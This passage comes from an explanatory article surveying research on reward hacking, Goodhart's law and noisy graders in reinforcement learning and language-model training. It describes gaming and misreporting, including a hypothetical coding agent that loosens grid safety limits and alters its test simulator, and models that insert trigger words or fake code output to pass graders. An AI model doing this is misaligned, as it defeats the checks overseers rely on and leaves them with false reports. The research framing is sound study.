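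In this triangle, the proxy can point up to about 27 degrees away from the true reward before the boat ends up circling. Other shapes allow much less. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) studies proxies that give a little reward for a step towards the goal as well as for the goal itself. Suppose, with invented numbers, that reaching the goal gives a reward of 100, but the agent then has to wait about 1,000 steps before trying again. Pursuing the goal averages about 0.1 per step. If the proxy also gives 5 for every step spent at an intermediate stage, an agent that stays there gets 5 per step and has no reason to go on to the goal.

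Even a reward of 0.2 at the intermediate stage would be enough to keep the agent there, because it can spend all its time at that stage but only about a thousandth of its time at the goal. The set of ways it can divide its time is therefore very thin in the goal's direction. The expert who gave a reward of 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty made a similar mistake, and the best policy under that reward was to drink forever.

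### How often does Goodharting happen?

Karwowski and colleagues tested how common the pattern is in small, randomly generated problems. Their environments included grids, a cliff the agent could slip off, trees, and random decision processes with between 2 and 512 states. In each, they drew two rewards at random and treated one as the true reward. They blended the two in different proportions to make ten proxies at various distances from the true reward, and optimised each proxy with increasing pressure.

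The true reward dropped in 19.3% of experiments across 30,400 data points, and most of the drops were small.

The team used value iteration, which computes a policy from a complete description of the environment. The agent did not have to explore or work out which actions had earned a reward, so better exploration or credit assignment could not have prevented these drops.

The 19.3% figure depends on how the team generated the problems. Designers do not make errors at random, so the rate for rewards written by people could be higher or lower. Pan and colleagues wrote their flawed rewards by hand and saw true reward fall for five of the nine.

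In further tests, proxies more distant from the true reward produced larger drops, which began at lower optimisation pressure. This fits the geometric explanation, but distance accounted for only about 8% of the variation in the size of the drop. Agents that discounted the future more heavily had slightly smaller drops. The number of states made no detectable difference, so the problem does not seem to go away in larger environments, at least within the range tested.

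### Rare but very large errors

The boat's proxy always overvalues targets. A proxy can also be right on average but occasionally very wrong, and a strong optimiser is likely to find those errors.

Suppose an answer's proxy reward is its true reward plus an unrelated error. If the true reward and the error follow bell curves of the same width centred on zero, answers with a proxy reward of 6 have an average true reward of 3, and answers with a proxy reward of 10 have an average of 5. On average, half of the proxy reward is error, but choosing answers with a higher proxy reward still helps. But if huge errors are much more common than hugely good answers, an extremely high proxy reward is almost always due to an error. As selection becomes stricter, the average true reward of the chosen answers then rises at first and later falls back towards the average for all answers.

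El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that the result of optimising a proxy depends on the tail of its error, meaning how quickly larger errors become rarer. They call Goodhart's law weak when optimising the proxy further is useless for the true goal, and strong when it is harmful. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) adds that the result depends on how heavy the error's tail is relative to the goal's.

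However, a proxy's errors are often related to the goal. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) analyses an example in which large errors tend to occur when the goal is poorly met. In that case, true reward falls faster when the error has a lighter tail, although lighter tails are normally safer. Error and goal are connected in the same way in CoastRunners, because the boat can hit so many targets only by giving up the race. The designer therefore has to know where a proxy makes large errors, as well as how often.

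### Is any flawed proxy completely safe?

Skalse and colleagues asked when a designer can be certain that raising the proxy will never lower the true reward. By the definition in the first section, two rewards are hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. The team proved that, if policies may act at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if it is trivial, meaning that it gives every policy the same value. A trivial proxy is safe but teaches the agent nothing. (The theorem leaves aside the case where the true reward is itself trivial.)

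The boat's triangle shows why. Policies with equal true reward lie on horizontal lines, and policies with equal proxy reward lie on sloping ones. Wherever two such lines cross, the proxy rises and the true reward falls in some direction. Even if the proxy gives progress a weight of 10, moving from (1, 1) to (1.5, 0.96) raises the proxy from 11 to 11.1 and lowers the true reward from 1 to 0.96.

Allowing policies to act at random rules out the exceptions. In the first section, a cleaning robot was rewarded for cleaning the attic and bedroom, although the kitchen mattered equally. That reward was unhackable because the robot either cleaned a room or left it alone. Now suppose the robot can clean a room some of the time. Cleaning only the attic earns 1 on both rewards. Cleaning the kitchen every time and the attic nine times out of ten earns 0.9 on the proxy and 1.9 on the true reward, so the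 proxy now ranks the worse policy higher.

Skalse and colleagues proved that any finite set of policies, such as all the deterministic ones, has an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward. For example, a proxy with a weight of 10 on progress is unhackable if the boat must stick to one behaviour. Racing is best under both rewards, and idling and circling both earn zero true reward, so the proxy can rank those two in either order without contradicting the true reward.

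*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a small error in this second theorem, which fails if the occupancy measures of all the policies lie on a single line. In that case, a proxy can only rank the policies in their true order, in reverse order or as all equal. The exception for finite sets has limited practical use because neural networks usually output probabilities, which can change by tiny amounts.

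The same paper extends the argument to agents that plan with a flawed model of their environment. When policies can vary freely, a model that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the real environment will rank some pair of policies in the wrong order, even if the reward is perfect. Even when these agents choose from a finite set of policies, a safe but imperfect model may not exist.

These theorems prove that a disagreement exists, but not that training will reach it or that it will matter. For example, with a weight of 10 on progress, a fully trained boat races. If training stops within 0.1 of the highest possible proxy reward of 20, the boat still earns at least 1.98 of the 2 available points of true reward. But this set of nearly optimal policies still counts as hackable, because the theorem covers any set in which the probabilities can vary slightly in every direction.

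Skalse and colleagues accept that their definition is strict, since it also counts complex behaviours with high true reward and low proxy reward. They say that an agent is very unlikely to solve climate change while learning to wash dishes. They worry more about simple behaviours with the same mismatch, because an agent may find them early in training and this may lead the designer to trust the proxy.

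They also write that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable and "so cannot be safely optimized". This goes further than the theorem supports, since they acknowledge that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. The theorem does support their practical advice to train with such rewards in a controlled setting and check the resulting policy before using it.

Others have narrowed the comparison. Laidlaw and colleagues consider the definition of Skalse and colleagues too restrictive and ask only whether optimising the proxy leads to less true reward than a base policy earned. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) keeps the definition but applies it to only two policies, a reference policy and the best policy under the proxy. A flawed proxy can pass that test, but the test does not cover the intermediate policies the agent learns during training.

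### What happens when the reward leaves something out?

A disagreement between two rewards may cause little loss, but *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) showed that the loss can be arbitrarily large when the proxy covers only some of the attributes people care about. In the paper's model, all the attributes compete for limited resources, the agent keeps improving the proxy as far as it can, and the designer never changes it.

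Their example is a system that recommends content. The designer cares equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but the proxy includes only the first two because the others are harder to measure. The four attributes compete for users' attention and screen space, so the sum of their squared values cannot exceed 100.

Suppose the system starts with 1 each for revenue and engagement and 7 each for diversity and well-being, a total of 16. If it shifts resources evenly, it reaches 5 for each attribute and a total of 20, the highest possible. The proxy is then 10, but it can still rise to a maximum of about 14.1, when revenue and engagement are about 7.1 each and the other two are zero. The total is then also about 14.1, lower than at the start.

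The loss is limited here because the system gains nothing by pushing diversity or well-being below zero. To make the loss arbitrarily large, the omitted attribute must be able to keep falling, and each further fall must free more resources for the proxy. Take two attributes, x and y, that can add up to at most 2, with a true reward of

(1 − e^(−x)) + (1 − e^(−y)).

Each extra unit of an attribute is worth less than the one before, and each unit lost hurts more. If the proxy counts only x, optimising it has this effect:

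| x (the proxy) | y (left out) | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.86 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.26 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.86 |
| 4 | −2 | −5.41 |
| 7 | −5 | −146.41 |

If y could not fall below zero, the worst outcome would be no worse than the start. If every unit of x and y were always worth the same, the true reward would not change, because each unit lost from y would add an equally valuable unit of x. The theorem therefore requires the omitted attribute to have a low enough minimum, and it also requires that moving far enough in any direction leads to something impossible or bad. (Formally, the set of possible states with at least a given true reward must be compact.) Under these conditions, the loss occurs whatever algorithm the agent uses.

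The result applies when the designer leaves an attribute out. Including every attribute but giving one the wrong weight can be much less harmful. If the designer includes both attributes in the formula above but gives the x part twice its proper weight, the optimum moves to x = 1.35 and y = 0.65, and the true reward falls only from 1.26 to 1.22. With a hundred times the proper weight, it falls to −1.72, which is bad but still limited. The boat was much more sensitive to its weights because its rewards were linear, so racing did not become more valuable as it became rarer.

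Another limitation is that the model fixes how much of each attribute is possible. A more skilful agent may be able to produce more of everything, as the larger networks did when they learned to fly better in Riverraid. The theorem applies once the agent can no longer improve the proxy without taking resources from something else.

### How much information must a safe reward contain?

A designer who notices a missing attribute can add it. But Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) that a sufficiently capable agent could go wrong in too many ways for a designer to rule them all out beforehand.

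In one hypothetical example, a coding agent maintains the software for an energy grid. It earns reward for reducing the number of outages and for passing regular tests in a simulator. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. The agent loosens the limits so that fewer shutdowns occur, and changes the simulator so that its code still passes the tests. It scores well on both measures, but the grid is now at serious risk of a catastrophic blackout. The designer could forbid these two tricks after thinking of them, but there may be a great many others.

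The paper's theorem puts a lower bound on how much information a safe reward must contain. It covers rewards that depend only on the outcome, and agents that know their environment and choose the best policy under the proxy. For the average true reward to reach a safety threshold V, the proxy must contain at least

(1/p) × [V log₂(V/b) + (1 − V) log₂((1 − V)/(1 − b))]

bits of information about the true reward. The bracket is the KL divergence between a coin that lands heads with probability V and one that lands heads with probability b. The other quantities are:

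- **Attainability, p.** This is the average probability that a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome if it tried, taken for the most attainable outcome.
- **Baseline, b.** This is roughly the average true reward when a capable agent optimises a reward unrelated to the designer's goal. The full theorem adds half a standard deviation.

The threshold is at most the best result an agent could expect without knowing anything about its environment or goal. For instance, a robot with an untrained network will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. The paper uses "catastrophe" to mean falling below the threshold, and so doing worse on average than an agent could without that knowledge.

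Marklund and colleagues illustrate the proof with a simple case. They sort all outcomes at random into 1/p groups, only one of which will be attainable. The designer does not know which one, so the reward has to identify a good outcome in each group. The formula therefore multiplies the information needed for one group by the number of groups.

Suppose attainability is one in a million, the threshold is 0.5 and the baseline is 0.01. In the simple case, this means that 1% of outcomes are safe and the agent should reach a safe one at least half the time. The bracket is

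0.5 log₂(0.5/0.01) + 0.5 log₂(0.5/0.99) ≈ 2.82 − 0.49 = 2.33 bits.

With a million groups, the reward takes up about 2.3 million bits, or 291 kilobytes, which is less than many photographs. Collecting that much information from human comparisons would be slow, since each one contains at most one bit, but the amount is far below the astronomical quantity the paper's conclusion depends on.

| Attainability | Baseline | Minimum information |
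|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 0.01 | 291 kilobytes |
| One in a million | 0.000001 | 1.1 megabytes |
| One in a trillion | 0.01 | 291 gigabytes |

The bound increases less than fourfold when the baseline is ten thousand times smaller, but a millionfold when attainability is a million times smaller. For moderate baselines like these, the conclusion therefore depends on attainability being far below one in a million.

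In the coding example, it could be. Marklund and colleagues define an outcome as the entire future history of prompts, data and logs. Any one such history is extremely unlikely to be attainable. They estimate that describing a single outcome might take terabytes, and that a safe reward might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

This estimate depends heavily on the assumption that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent. If they were, an agent that learned a blackout on Monday is bad would know nothing more about a blackout on Tuesday, and the designer would need an enormous list of outcomes and their rewards. But real preferences have patterns, so a short rule against blackouts covers a huge number of histories, and a reward model can generalise from its training examples, though not always correctly.

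The paper partly addresses this with a second theorem, which divides outcomes into groups that have the same true reward. The agent can now generalise perfectly within a group but not at all between groups, and p becomes the attainability of a whole group. Marklund and colleagues argue that this makes little difference, because similar outcomes should be about equally attainable. To get exactly the same bound, they assume that the environment is deterministic and that all outcomes in a group are attainable in the same circumstances.

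Suppose each group contains 1,000 outcomes, and each outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable. If the outcomes in a group are either all attainable or all unattainable, the chance that at least one is attainable is also one in a million, and the bound stays at 2.3 million bits. If they are attainable independently, that chance rises to about one in a thousand, and the bound drops to about 2,300 bits.

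Broader groups could lower the bound further. A capable agent could probably keep the grid running for a year in almost any circumstances, so the group of all outcomes in which the grid keeps running would have an attainability close to 1, and the bound would be only about 2.3 bits. But these outcomes would not all be equally good, because in some the agent would have loosened the safety limits and been lucky. The designer would have to split the group, and how finely depends on how complicated people's preferences are, which the theorem takes as given.

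The theorem also assumes that what is good is independent of what is attainable, and that the designer knows nothing about the environment beyond what the true reward reveals. Engineers who write a reward for an energy grid know a good deal about what grids and their software can do, so they can concentrate on outcomes that might happen. The designer in the theorem has to prepare for every group in case it is the attainable one.

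## Which flaws in a reward can a stronger optimiser overcome?

A stronger optimiser can often learn the intended behaviour from a faulty reward that still ranks behaviours correctly on average, as many do. When a reward ranks behaviours in the wrong order, optimising harder makes the behaviour worse.

Adding the same amount to the reward at every step is usually as harmless as doubling every reward, unless the agent controls how long an episode lasts. For example, a boat might earn 2 for a race that takes 20 steps and nothing for idling. If a faulty sensor adds 0.1 per step, the boat earns 4 by racing but 10 by idling for 100 steps.

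Random noise is harmless in the long run if it averages zero. Take two options whose true rewards differ by 0.1, and add noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each measurement. After one try of each, the worse option looks better about 47% of the time. After n tries of each, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of √(2/n). The true gap equals two standard errors when

0.1 = 2√(2/n), which gives n = 800.

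A gap of 0.01 would need 80,000 tries of each option. This is expensive, but more computing can pay for it.

A pass/fail grader that gives the wrong verdict 20% of the time, at random, also preserves the order. A method that truly succeeds 60% of the time passes 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 56% of the time, and one that succeeds 50% of the time still passes 50%. The gap shrinks from 10 percentage points to 6, so the agent needs about 550 attempts at each method for the gap to reach two standard errors, compared with about 200 under a perfect grader.

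The outcome is very different if there is also a shortcut that never solves the task but always passes.

| Method | True success rate | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Better method | 60% | 56% |
| Worse method | 50% | 50% |
| Shortcut | 0% | 100% |

The shortcut passes every time, while the better method has only a 0.3% chance of passing ten attempts in a row. Over a hundred attempts, that chance is practically zero, so more data only makes the agent more certain of the wrong choice. Averaging removes errors that the grader makes independently on each attempt, but not an error it repeats whenever it grades the same behaviour.

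### Correcting for known error rates

An agent that knows how often its reward is wrong can correct for the noise instead of waiting for it to average out. In *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, Wang, Liu and Li (2018) described the errors with a confusion matrix, a table of how often each true reward turns into each observed one. They used the matrix to calculate a surrogate reward that equals the true reward on average.

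For the grader with 20% errors, the surrogate is 4/3 for a pass and −1/3 for a fail. A correct answer then earns 0.8 × 4/3 − 0.2 × 1/3 = 1 on average, and a wrong one earns 0.2 × 4/3 − 0.8 × 1/3 = 0. The surrogate varies more than the true reward, so learning takes longer. In their bound on the number of samples needed, the noise contributes a factor of 1/(1 − e₊ − e₋)², where e₊ and e₋ are the error rates for good and bad outcomes. With 20% errors both ways, this factor is about 2.8, roughly the ratio of 550 attempts to 200. With 45% errors it is 100, and with 50% the verdicts contain no information about whether an answer is correct.

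Wang and colleagues tested the method on CartPole, where an agent balances a pole on a cart and earns a reward of 1 for each step, up to 200. They randomly turned some of these rewards into −1. The scores below are for DDQN.

| Noise level | Trained on noisy rewards | Trained on surrogate rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 187.8 | 181.4 |
| 0.3 | 168.6 | 198.7 |
| 0.7 | 11.8 | 195.2 |

Slow learning alone probably doesn't explain the score of 11.8. Once more than half of the rewards have become −1, each step lowers the agent's total reward on average. Although the errors are random, the agent can choose how many steps to take, so its best policy is to drop the pole at once.

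When the team did not know the error rates, they treated the reward seen most often for each state and action as the true one. This fails for any state where the observed reward is usually wrong. *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards* (2024) extends the noise model to continuous rewards and to perturbations that change which policy is best.

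### Noisy graders for language models

The graders used to train language models make many mistakes. A simple one may treat "1/2" and "0.5" as different answers. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of such errors. In one, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, but accepted no wrong ones. A language model grader rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones.

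Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, asked whether errors like these only slow training or can reverse it. Their answer depends on one number,

J = (share of correct answers that pass) − (share of wrong answers that pass).

J is about 0.9 for that rule-based checker, 0.5 for the language model and 0.6 for the grader with 20% random errors. If p is the probability that the model gives a bad answer, then in a simplified model of GRPO

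dp/dt = −η (J/σ) p²(1 − p)²,

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the grader's verdicts. When J is positive, p shrinks towards zero however noisy the grader is. When J is zero, training has no direction, and when J is negative, bad answers take over. Rad and colleagues summarise the case of positive J as "rate, not fate".

The slowdown can still be considerable. Late in training, p falls as 1/t² if the grader never rejects a correct answer, but only as 1/t if it sometimes does. With these false rejections, cutting the remaining bad answers tenfold takes about ten times as long, instead of about three times. The equation also shows that even with a perfect grader, optimisation changes nothing if the model never produces a correct answer (p = 1), which is the exploration problem again.

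Some experiments fit this picture well. Gupta and Joshi describe one by Lv and colleagues in which Qwen2.5-7B was trained with the rewards reversed on 40% of the questions. Its accuracy on MATH-500 still rose from 4.82% to 72.02%, compared with 75.85% without the errors. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% reversed, where J is 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning. El Mansouri and colleagues found losses of 0.2 to 30.7 points, using a fixed amount of training and a penalty for moving away from the starting model. J also doesn't distinguish between the two types of error. In experiments by Rad and colleagues, a grader with J = 0.3 led to a score of 16.0 when it mostly rejected correct answers and 14.6 when it mostly accepted wrong ones, compared with 20.8 for clean rewards.

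Zhu and Kang tested non-random errors by replacing reference answers with wrong answers the model itself had given, so the grader rewarded mistakes the model was already inclined to make. Replacing 10% of the references lowered accuracy by 1.5 points on average over five benchmarks, and replacing all of them lowered it by 9.8. A correction based on error rates did not help, even when the researchers supplied the true rates, because such corrections assume that all wrong answers are equally likely to pass. Here, one particular wrong answer always passed.

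### Errors a model can learn to trigger

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) call a grader's error random if, among answers of the same true quality, it doesn't depend on the question or the answer. A systematic error does, so a model may learn to trigger or avoid it. The researchers added errors to a perfect grader and used it to train OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-1.7B-Base on sums with long decimals.

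| Error added to the grader | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Gives some wrong verdicts at random | Slower learning |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | Slower learning |
| Rejects correct answers in English | Much slower learning |
| Accepts answers that are roughly right | Stalls below the clean result |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | Stalls below the clean result |
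| Accepts anything containing "python" | Collapses |

The models worked around graders that rejected correct answers. When English answers earned no reward, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo inserted repetitive words that got its answers past the language detector. Both then improved at arithmetic, because only correct answers could pass. A model can get around a systematic error in the grader and still learn the task, as long as correct answers have some way to pass.

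A wrong answer could earn full reward with either of the two trigger words. The model that learned to use "Certainly" mostly kept its correct working and put the word in front, so nearly every answer passed and training stalled. The model that learned to use "python" began writing imitation code and inventing the code's output. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracy of 64.3% with "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python", compared with 85.6% with a clean grader.

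Egashira and colleagues say the difference depends on how good the answers containing a trigger already are. They grade every answer with the perfect grader, score it relative to the others in its group, as GRPO does, and average these scores over the answers that contain the trigger. If two of four answers are correct, the correct ones score +1 and the wrong ones −1, so a trigger that appears only in a wrong answer gets −1. Common triggers with negative scores tended to cause collapse, while those with positive scores tended to cause a plateau. Rare triggers with negative scores usually died out before the model learned to use them.

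A lower error rate did not guarantee a better result. The grader that accepted roughly right answers allowed them to be either too high or too low. A version that allowed errors in only one direction made fewer mistakes at the start, but training ended worse, especially for OLMo. This is probably because errors in both directions partly cancelled out, while errors in one direction pushed the model towards consistently over- or underestimating.

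Longer training did not reliably solve these problems. Using the perfect grader on every tenth step prevented most of the damage from a plateau, but preventing a collapse required using it on every second step. Even then, the models usually kept producing the trigger alongside correct working.

The flaws in real graders are harder to exploit than a magic word. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined the incomplete tests for a set of programming problems and found that training did not, on average, make models exploit the gaps more. Close to half of the reward wrongly given because of these gaps went to programs with real bugs. A systematic error can therefore stay small if the model does not find a repeatable way to trigger it, although models do find such ways when they learn to hack their graders.

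### Can random rewards improve a model?

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems with several rewards, including one decided by a coin toss. Their result seems to make the quality of the reward almost irrelevant. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before training.

| Reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
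| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| Chosen incorrect answers | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in a box, right or wrong | 13.8 |

A coin toss gives every policy the same expected reward, so it cannot favour good mathematics, and the improvement must come from somewhere else. Shao and colleagues first pointed to the model's habit of working through problems in Python-like code without running it. Its answers were correct 60.9% of the time when it did this and 28.0% when it did not. Training on any of these rewards raised the habit's frequency from 65% to around 90% or more.

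This accounts for only part of the 21-point gain. At those accuracies, using code 65% of the time gives 0.65 × 60.9 + 0.35 × 28.0 = 49.4%, the model's starting score. Using it 90% of the time gives 57.6%, about 8 points higher.

The team's revised paper adds a reason why rewards decided by coin toss would strengthen an existing habit. GRPO limits how far an update can change the probability of each word, typically to between 0.8 and 1.2 times its previous value. A word with a probability of 0.01 reaches its upper limit at 0.012. A word with a probability of 0.9 can't reach its limit of 1.08, because no probability exceeds 1. The limit therefore blocks some of the random increases for unlikely words but none for very likely ones, which favours whatever the model already tends to do.

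Other researchers think the gain arises because the model had memorised benchmark problems. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, reproduced the gain on MATH-500, then gave the model only the first 60% of each problem. It completed the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. It could not do this for any problem in a newer set. They then trained the model on freshly generated arithmetic that it could not have memorised. Correct rewards produced steady improvement, random rewards gave no reliable gain, and reversed rewards quickly made the model worse. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) likewise proposes that spurious rewards lead Qwen models to retrieve memorised answers.

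Some of the improvement may also come from an unfairly low starting score. Wu and colleagues found that the untrained model did much better without the official chat template, and that much of the apparent gain from training only brought the model up to that level. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu raise a similar objection to several reinforcement learning papers, including this one, and argue that a trained model should at least beat the original model when the original is carefully prompted.

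The disagreement continues in two further papers. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) finds that limiting the updates mainly changes how varied the model's output is and provides little learning signal. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained a version of OLMo-2 on random strings of text with random rewards, and the results differed sharply depending on whether the prompt also contained an instruction to solve a maths problem. The paper's explanation is that random updates can sometimes make a skill more usable if the model already has it and the prompt brings it out.

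None of these explanations involves an optimiser extracting the intended goal from a bad reward. In the original experiments, random rewards did little for Llama and OLMo models and sometimes made them worse. They gave Qwen a much smaller advantage on AIME 2025, a competition written after the model's training data ended. In the abstract of their revised paper, Shao and colleagues accept that such gains can occur without "genuine capability improvements". Researchers who claim that a model learned from a flawed reward should therefore also report how the same model performs after training with random rewards.

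### When the agent cannot tell which rewards are wrong

An agent that knew which of its rewards were false could ignore them. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studied whether an agent could identify the false rewards itself. In its version of a Markov decision process, each state has a true reward between 0 and 1, and a corruption function determines the reward the agent observes there. CoastRunners fits this description, because the observed reward in the lagoon is higher than the true one. So does a household robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and reports the maximum.

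"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" (Everitt et al., 2017) measures failure by regret, the amount of true reward an agent loses compared with the best policy for its environment. Its "no free lunch" theorem states that if any true reward and any corruption are possible, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half the largest regret any agent could have.

The proof pairs each environment with one in which every true reward r becomes 1 − r, so a state worth 0.9 in the first is worth 0.1 in the second. The corruption makes the observed rewards identical, so the agent must behave the same way in both. Over t steps, its true rewards in the two environments add up to t, so doing better in one means doing equally worse in the other. However well the robot explores, it cannot tell whether the shower's reward is false and baking cakes is good, or the other way round.

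The theorem is less surprising than it sounds because it allows every conceivable corruption. Wang and colleagues avoid it by assuming that errors follow a fixed random pattern. Everitt and colleagues also proved a result for much easier environments, where most states have a fairly high true reward, the agent can go anywhere and stay there, and only a few states are corrupt. Even there, an ordinary agent can lose almost all the available true reward, because the state that looks best may be corrupt. With ten states that might be corrupt, the worst-case loss is 0.9 per step. An agent that treats the observed reward only as evidence about the true one can do just as badly if it cannot tell which states are corrupt.

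In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns the reward of a state only by being in it, so it gets no evidence that a reward in the lagoon is inflated. To solve this, Everitt and colleagues consider agents that can learn about a state from elsewhere, such as from a human's evaluation, an expert's actions or stories about what people value. Suppose that observations made from at most q states are false. The agent can learn the true reward of a state if it can observe it from one state known to be safe, or from more than 2q states. With q = 1, three states are enough, because at least two of the three observations will be correct.

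In the boat example, observers at the dock, the starting line and the finish could each report on the lagoon. If one has a broken sensor, the other two can correct it, but if all three count the targets the boat hits, they will agree that circling is excellent. The theorem covers faults that depend on where the observer is, and Everitt and colleagues note that handling biased stories or irrational humans requires different assumptions. Automatic graders often share errors. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading language models, acting as judges, provided only about as much evidence as two independent judges would.

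### Is reward enough?

Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) made a far more ambitious case for optimisation in *Reward is enough*. They proposed that maximising reward is enough to produce intelligence and its associated abilities, such as perception and learning. Course slides from McGill University present the idea as a thought experiment and give the example of a kitchen robot that maximises cleanliness. To do this well in a real kitchen, the robot would have to recognise objects, plan and remember where things go, although it is rewarded only for cleanliness.

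The proposal is related to Richard Sutton's older reward hypothesis, which holds that any goal or purpose can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly when this is true. They describe a goal as a set of preferences between histories, or between gambles over histories, and require five properties:

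- **Completeness.** Any two gambles can be compared, even if the answer is that they are equally good.
- **Transitivity.** Anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- **Independence.** A preference for A over B survives when each becomes one possible outcome of an otherwise identical gamble.
- **Continuity.** If B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
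- **Temporal γ-indifference.** Putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the difference in their value by a discount for that step, between 0 and 1.

The first four axioms are the standard ones for expected utility, and they imply that each whole history has a value u. The fifth allows that value to be split into steps, so that u(step, then history) = r(step) + γ(step) × u(history). Preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if such a reward r and discount γ exist. The result also covers a designer whose goals differ from the agent's own.

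Real goals can break these rules. Someone who cannot weigh justice against mercy does not have complete preferences. Abel and colleagues showed in 2021 that some rankings of policies cannot come from any reward that depends only on the latest step. For example, suppose a boat should pass two gates on the same side, whether left or right. If each gate has its own rewards for left and right, the combined total for left-left and right-right equals the combined total for left-right and right-left. The two good routes therefore can't both score higher than the two bad ones. A reward that also depended on the boat's side at the first gate would solve this.

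Some critics of Silver and colleagues' hypothesis doubt that a reward should be a single number. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley (2022) respond to the hypothesis on safety grounds in *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*. They and others favour rewards with several components, partly because an agent that maximises one number may sacrifice something important to increase it. TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) objects that the hypothesis is so vague that it is nearly meaningless, and that its supporters repeat it without specific evidence.

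Even if the hypothesis is true, it doesn't make a flawed reward safe to optimise. It implies that a designer could in principle write down a sufficient reward, not that the designer has done so. For the boat, a reward that counts only progress would suffice, but an agent trained on target points will not discover that reward by maximising the points. The agent may well become intelligent anyway. For example, a kitchen robot rewarded according to a dirt sensor would need to perceive and plan even to cover the sensor.

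In their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton proposed that agents should get their rewards from measurable consequences in the world, such as exam results or a user's heart rate, instead of from people judging their actions in advance. The user would state a goal, a neural network would combine the relevant measurements into a reward, and the combination would change over time based on the user's satisfaction.

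Measurements like these can correct a human judge who wrongly expects a plan to work, but they are still proxies. If an agent asked to improve someone's fitness is rewarded for lowering their resting heart rate, it could use beta blockers, which lower heart rate without making anyone fitter. More heart-rate data would only confirm that the drug lowers heart rate, so the correction would have to come from a different measurement or from a user who noticed they weren't getting fitter.

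## Does it help to optimise less?

The fitness agent might begin by suggesting more exercise and turn to beta blockers only when it has to lower the heart rate further, so its designer could keep the flawed reward and limit how hard the agent pursues it. The boat with weak exploration benefited from such a limit by luck, because it learned to race before it could find the lagoon. To get the same benefit on purpose, a designer needs to know something more, such as roughly how wrong the reward is or which existing behaviour is safe.

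### When should training stop?

True reward often rises before it falls, so the simplest kind of restraint is to stop training in time. The designer usually can't measure the true reward, but can measure how fast the proxy is rising. Karwowski and colleagues base a stopping rule on this. The designer first assumes that the proxy points at most an angle θ away from the true reward. Training continues as long as

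(gain in proxy reward) / (distance moved) ≥ sin θ × ‖R‖,

where the distance is between occupancy measures and ‖R‖ is the length of the arrow that represents the proxy. It stops before the first step that falls short. Such a step would lower at least one of the rewards within the angle θ, and the designer can't rule out that this is the true one. (The loop in the paper's pseudocode has the inequality the wrong way round.)

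If the designer knows the exact angle, the right-hand side for the boat equals 1 whatever weight the proxy gives to race progress. The boat always passes the test while it has idle time left to use up, so the rule only matters when the boat reaches the edge of the triangle.

| Weight on progress | Angle | Proxy gain per unit of distance on the edge | Rule | True reward with the rule | True reward after full training |
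|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45° | 0.45 | Stop | 1.33 | 0 |
| 1.9 | 28° | 0.04 | Stop | 1.55 | 0 |
| 2.1 | 25° | 0.04 | Stop | 1.57 | 2 |
| 10 | 6° | 3.58 | Continue | 2 | 2 |

With a weight of 2.1, the boat earns about a fifth less true reward under the rule than it would have without it. The rule can't avoid this loss and still protect the boat with a weight of 1.9, because the two look almost the same at that point.

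The rule depends on the assumed angle. If the designer of the first boat assumed it was at most 15°, the threshold would be 0.37 and the boat would carry on into the lagoon. Assuming too large an angle can only make training stop too early.

Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule on the same random problems in which true reward had dropped 19.3% of the time. With the rule, it never dropped. But the agents lost some true reward by stopping, from about 10% on average in the random decision processes to 44% in the environment with the cliff. The median loss in the random decision processes was only about 0.1%, and some agents there ended up with more true reward than full training would have given them. Losses were also smaller when the proxy was close to the true reward.

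Occupancy measures are hard to estimate in a large environment. The angle is easier to estimate if the designer has some costly way of measuring the true reward, such as expert judgement. Karwowski and colleagues suggest that such a designer could pause training at the stopping point, collect more information about the reward, and then resume with a better proxy.

### Picking from the good plans at random

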